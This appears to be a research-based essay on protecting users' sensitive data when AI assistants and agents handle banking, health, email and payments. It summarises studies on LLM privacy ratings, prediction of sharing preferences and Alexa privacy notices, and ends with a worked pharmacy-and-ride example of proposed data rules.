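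OpenAI began letting US Pro subscribers link their bank accounts to ChatGPT on 15 May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts*. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or move money (Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Lets ChatGPT Pro Users Link Bank Accounts for Finance Planning*). People draw the same line in surveys between financial behaviour and credentials. Users choose whether OpenAI may train on their finance chats.

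OpenAI deletes synced health and bank data within 30 days after the user disconnects the account, but this rule sets no time limit for accounts that stay connected. Health details that have entered a conversation remain until the user deletes the conversation.

Protection for email and files depends on where the data came from. OpenAI doesn't use data from connected Google apps, or anything derived from that data, to train its generalised models or for adverts. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* lists three exceptions: conversations the user submits as feedback, data the user pastes or uploads by hand, and data that appear in ChatGPT's response. The last exception is broad, since people connect an inbox mainly to get answers about its contents.

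Other companies' controls also tend to sort data by account or action. Meta, for example, lets users choose whether Muse can only read mail or also send it. Such controls treat a pharmacy receipt and a shoe advert in the same inbox the same way.

### Finding sensitive data in ordinary text

Synced medical records arrive with a label, but typed messages don't, so protecting data by category requires software that can recognise sensitive text. Language models are the obvious tool. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) tested how well they match human judgement.

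The researchers collected 250 texts from ten sources, including work emails, medical questions, confessions on Reddit, tweets and restaurant reviews. They asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate 20 texts each, from 1 ("harmless") to 5 ("extremely private"), so about 55 people rated each text. Thirteen language models rated all 250 on the same scale.

People often disagreed, scoring 0.39 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their comments help explain why. Some judged by topic and considered anything about mental health private. Others looked for names and places, and one called any text harmless if it didn't identify the writer. The second approach matches the behaviour of chatbot users who discuss their health freely but leave out their names.

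The models' ratings closely tracked the average human rating, but they agreed with an individual's ratings only about as well as two people agree with each other. The models are therefore good enough for setting a default, but not for determining what a particular user considers private.

Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models tend to overestimate how private a text is, but in their detailed results this seems to be true mostly of small models. The average human rating was 2.4, and the four smallest models averaged between 2.9 and 3.6. Six of the 13 models, including all three from OpenAI, averaged below 2.4.

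The larger models' errors also followed a pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated posts from a mental health forum as more private than people did (3.5 against 3.2), but rated blog posts as much less private (1.4 against 2.1). It gave every tweet the lowest possible score, while people averaged 1.6. A filter built on such a model would catch the posts about depression and let the everyday ones through, yet Chen and colleagues' agent worked out a volunteer's commute and family home from everyday posts. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge differently. But rating one text at a time will miss anything revealed only by combining several.

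### People differ, so whose ranking should count?

A default based on the average will be wrong for many people. Meisenbacher and colleagues' results show this for text, and the even split over account credentials shows it for agents. One answer is for software to start from the ranking and then learn each person's preferences.

Wu and colleagues built a system of this kind from the answers to their survey, combining two methods. In one, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) receives a short description of the user, covering age group, gender, education, experience with AI and views on privacy. It also receives the user's past decisions, each with the request, the tool and the type of data. It then predicts whether the user would allow a new request and gives a confidence score.

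The other method, collaborative filtering, is often used to recommend films. The software starts with a grid that has a row for each person and a column for each request, filled in with the known decisions. It then gives each person and each request a list of numbers, based on the connections between them, so that people who decide alike have similar lists. To predict a missing decision, it multiplies the person's list by the request's list, number by number, and adds up the results. A high total means the person will probably say yes. If two people have agreed on everything so far and one refuses to share a passport scan, the software is more likely to predict that the other will refuse too.

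The combined system passes the collaborative filter's most confident predictions to the language model as extra text. The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, always predicting answers it had not seen. It was right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed.

Because people allowed 69% of the requests, a program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time, but it would have overridden every refusal. With no past decisions to learn from, the researchers' system was right only 66.9% of the time. Giving it decisions on one to four earlier requests raised this to 77.7%. When the system acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

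Accuracy varied greatly with the type of data:

| Type of data | Correct predictions | Notable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies, fitness goals | 100% | None |
| Driver's licence number | 71.4% | Refused 66.7% of requests that people allowed |
| Employment details | 63.6% | Granted 28.6% of requests that people refused |
| Travel history | 63.2% | Granted 28.6% of requests that people refused |
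| Payment method details | 59.1% | Refused 87.5% of requests that people allowed |

The system is most reliable in cases where people hardly need it. Wrongly granting access to travel history is worse than wrongly refusing payment details, because the user can step in to complete a purchase but can't take back the travel data.

Wu and colleagues also scored the system only on "always share" and "never share" decisions. For data that a task needed, these made up about 45% of decisions. In the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, and many of them might not want a prediction, however accurate. A system that learns from past decisions will also repeat past mistakes, and participants in the study often shared data they had correctly judged unnecessary.

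Predictions from a general profile are much less accurate. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models descriptions of 1,000 real people's demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and asked the models to predict each person's answers about sharing data. The answers came from five published surveys, including those by Tran, Wu and Zufferey and their colleagues. A prediction counted as correct if it matched exactly on a scale with four or five points, or came within 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

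The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted correctly 40.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing on a five-point scale. The models averaged about 35% without any description of the person, and knowing the person's experience and attitudes added only about three points. Larger models and longer reasoning barely helped. Predictions were worst for a survey about medical advice from chatbots and for people with a lot of AI experience, who are the most likely to use an agent.

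These results aren't directly comparable with the 85.1%, because a yes-or-no answer is much easier to guess than a point on a scale. But both studies suggest that people's stated attitudes don't predict their choices well. A company should therefore start everyone on the same protective defaults, learn only from decisions the user has made, and keep asking about payment details and logins even when the software predicts the user's answer with high confidence.

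### What a ranking leaves out

Inference is a more serious problem for protection by category than disagreement over the rankings. An assistant can follow strict rules about medical records and still infer a pregnancy from a shopping list. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, describe a similar gap in phone settings, where someone turns off location sharing in every social media app but reveals their location by posting about their neighbourhood or school.

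One reply is to classify a conclusion by what it reveals. If an assistant works out from restaurant bookings that someone has coeliac disease, the note it saves is medical data and should have the same protection as a diagnosis. This can work for conclusions that the assistant saves, for example in its memory, because software can check each new entry. Washington State's health data law already covers facts that a company infers. The rule doesn't cover conclusions that nobody has drawn yet, so a thief who steals a year of restaurant bookings could still infer the disease from them.

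A high sensitivity ranking is a good reason to add protection, because most people agree on which data belong at the top, but a low ranking is a poor reason to remove it. Low-ranked data can be used to infer facts that people would have ranked near the top. Lifestyle data, for example, don't need a permission prompt, which people would soon tire of, but they do need an expiry date and a rule that the company uses them only for the service the person asked for. Limiting protection to high-ranked data would also leave religion and sexual orientation with little protection, because the people most at risk from exposure are too few to move the average.

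Rankings also reflect what people know. Participants in the voice studies by Kröger and colleagues and by Gómez Ortega and colleagues grew more wary once they saw what recordings can reveal, so protections based on today's rankings are more likely to be too weak than too strict.

People who rank a card number above a diagnosis may be overestimating how much they would lose if the number were stolen. But strict protection of card numbers causes little inconvenience, because an assistant rarely needs one except to make a payment, which is worth a moment's attention anyway. Where people underestimate a risk, companies can correct for it by giving extra protection to data that can cause serious or lasting harm, such as location history, wherever surveys rank them.

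### Warnings that people will put up with

People are more likely to ignore privacy prompts when they see them often. One Alexa user interviewed for *Privacy by Voice* (Sabir et al., 2026) compared frequent warnings to the terms and conditions that people click through without reading.

The researchers first interviewed 21 users about Alexa skills, voice apps that can ask for personal data aloud. Most were happy to share harmless data by voice but preferred the permission system for sensitive data. Several wanted sensitive-data warnings that nobody could switch off, and a few suggested a PIN or biometric check.

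From these interviews the researchers designed 20 spoken notices that differed in five ways:

- whether the skill needed the data it asked for;
- whether Alexa waited for the user's permission or simply carried on;
- whether the notice came before the request or after the user had answered;
- whether an alert also appeared on the user's phone;
- whether the notice was in Alexa's usual voice or a different one.

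They then showed 160 American smart speaker owners videos of a to-do list skill. In one version, the skill asked for a phone number to send text reminders. In the other, it asked for a home address, which the task didn't require, to "complete the profile". Each person watched five notices and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like Alexa to adopt each one.

People clearly preferred a notice in Alexa's usual voice that came before the request. With the phone number, the best-rated design averaged 4.03, while the same message given in a different voice after the answer averaged 2.51. A phone alert made no measurable difference.

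The voice of the notice was the most important factor only for the phone number, although Sabir and colleagues make the claim more generally. For the unnecessary address, timing had a larger effect. The odds of a higher rating were about 0.3 times as high for a late notice as for an early one, and about 0.55 times as high for a different voice as for the usual one. This makes sense because a warning about a needless request is useless once the person has answered it.

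It is less clear whether people want Alexa to wait for permission. In Alexa's usual voice, the notice that waited scored higher for the address (3.93 against 3.55), while the one that carried on scored slightly higher for the phone number (4.03 against 3.93). In a different voice, the notice that waited scored higher for both. Across all the designs, waiting had no significant effect, and the researchers couldn't fully separate its effect from that of timing. It is still sensible to stop the conversation only when a request doesn't fit the task, because that limits interruptions to the requests that most need a decision.

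The ratings only measure how much people liked each notice. Participants weren't sharing their own data, so the study can't show whether any notice would have made people more careful. Some interviewees had suggested a different voice so that users would realise another company was asking, and a voice people dislike might still do that better. The study also covers only two items, both identifying data, and the notice didn't name either. One participant wanted it to mention the home address. It remains untested whether people would accept more interruptions for a diagnosis than for a phone number.

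Of the 160 participants, 63 wanted a privacy notice only the first time they used a skill, 60 wanted one whenever a skill asked for personal data, and 31 wanted one occasionally. The notices lasted about ten seconds, which is long for a simple request such as setting a reminder. As a compromise, assistants could use a sensitivity ranking to give a notice on first use for most data and every time for the few most sensitive types.

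Another way to reduce prompts is to let people change what they've shared afterwards. Xu and Li showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine AI tools for managing privacy across phone apps. The three that ranked highest all dealt with data the person had already shared. One of them would periodically check in with users and adjust past sharing to fit their current preferences. People may like such tools because they don't have to make a decision in the middle of a task. But these tools can't take back data that someone has already copied, and a tool that reviews everything a person has shared needs access to all of it.

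### A pharmacy bill and a ride home

A woman leaving a pharmacy might ask the agent on her phone to pay her bill there and book her a ride home. Even this simple request involves every category of data. The table lists proposed rules for handling each item under the approach argued for above. The retention periods apply only to the assistant's own copy, since the pharmacy and the ride company keep their own records.

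| Item | Category | Default | Notice | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Financial credentials | Ask every time, and pay with a single-use number | Before payment, with the amount and the payee | Number expires after the payment |
| Pharmacy login | Financial credentials | Keep in a secure store that the language model can't read | On first use | Until she removes it |
| Amount and bill number | Financial behaviour | Read this bill only | Part of the payment notice | 90 days, in case of a dispute |
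| Names of medicines | Medical | Don't read, because the payment doesn't need them | Only if the pharmacy requires them | None |
| Name and phone number | Identifying | Share with the pharmacy and the ride company only | On first use with each company | Stay in her profile, with no extra copies |
| Home address | Identifying | Share with the ride company only | Part of the ride confirmation | Stays in her profile, with no extra copies |
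| Current location | Tracking | Take one reading when booking | On first use, before the reading | Until the ride ends |
| Preference for a quiet car | Lifestyle | Use freely for rides | None | One year after last use |
| Log of both errands together | Medical and tracking, by inference | Keep out of memory, training and advertising | Visible in an activity list | 30 days |

The first time the agent needs her location, it asks separately for permission to use it. After that, one question is enough for both the payment and the ride. Before doing anything, the agent could say in its usual voice that it will pay Hill Street Pharmacy $24 with her saved card and then book a ride home from where she is, and ask whether to go ahead. This tells her who gets the money, how much, and what else the agent will use.

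The agent can safely predict that she still wants a quiet car, but it should ask her about the card each time, even if she has said yes many times. Wu and colleagues' system did worst on payment details, and undoing an unwanted payment is harder than answering a question.

If the pharmacy's payment page also asks for her date of birth to sign her up to a loyalty scheme, the agent should leave the box blank, because the bill doesn't require it. If the page won't accept the payment without it, the agent should stop, tell her what the pharmacy wants and why, and wait for an answer. When the skill in the Alexa study asked for data the task didn't need, participants also gave the highest rating to a notice that waited for an answer.

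Her privacy is harder to protect from the ride company. It never sees the bill, but it learns that she was picked up outside a pharmacy. If the pharmacy belongs to a fertility clinic or an HIV clinic, the pickup point reveals more about her health than the amount she paid. The agent could offer to set the pickup at the nearest corner, a minute's walk away, but it should let her decide, because she may be ill or carrying bags.

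The last row of the table holds the data that a ranking is most likely to miss. Few people would call a payment or a taxi ride sensitive, and a log entry for one evening reveals little. But a year of entries shows how often she collects medicine, when she tends to get home, and when that routine changed. She never typed any of this into a chat, so no filter on her messages would catch it. Deleting the log after 30 days limits how much anyone can piece together, without requiring her to answer any prompts.
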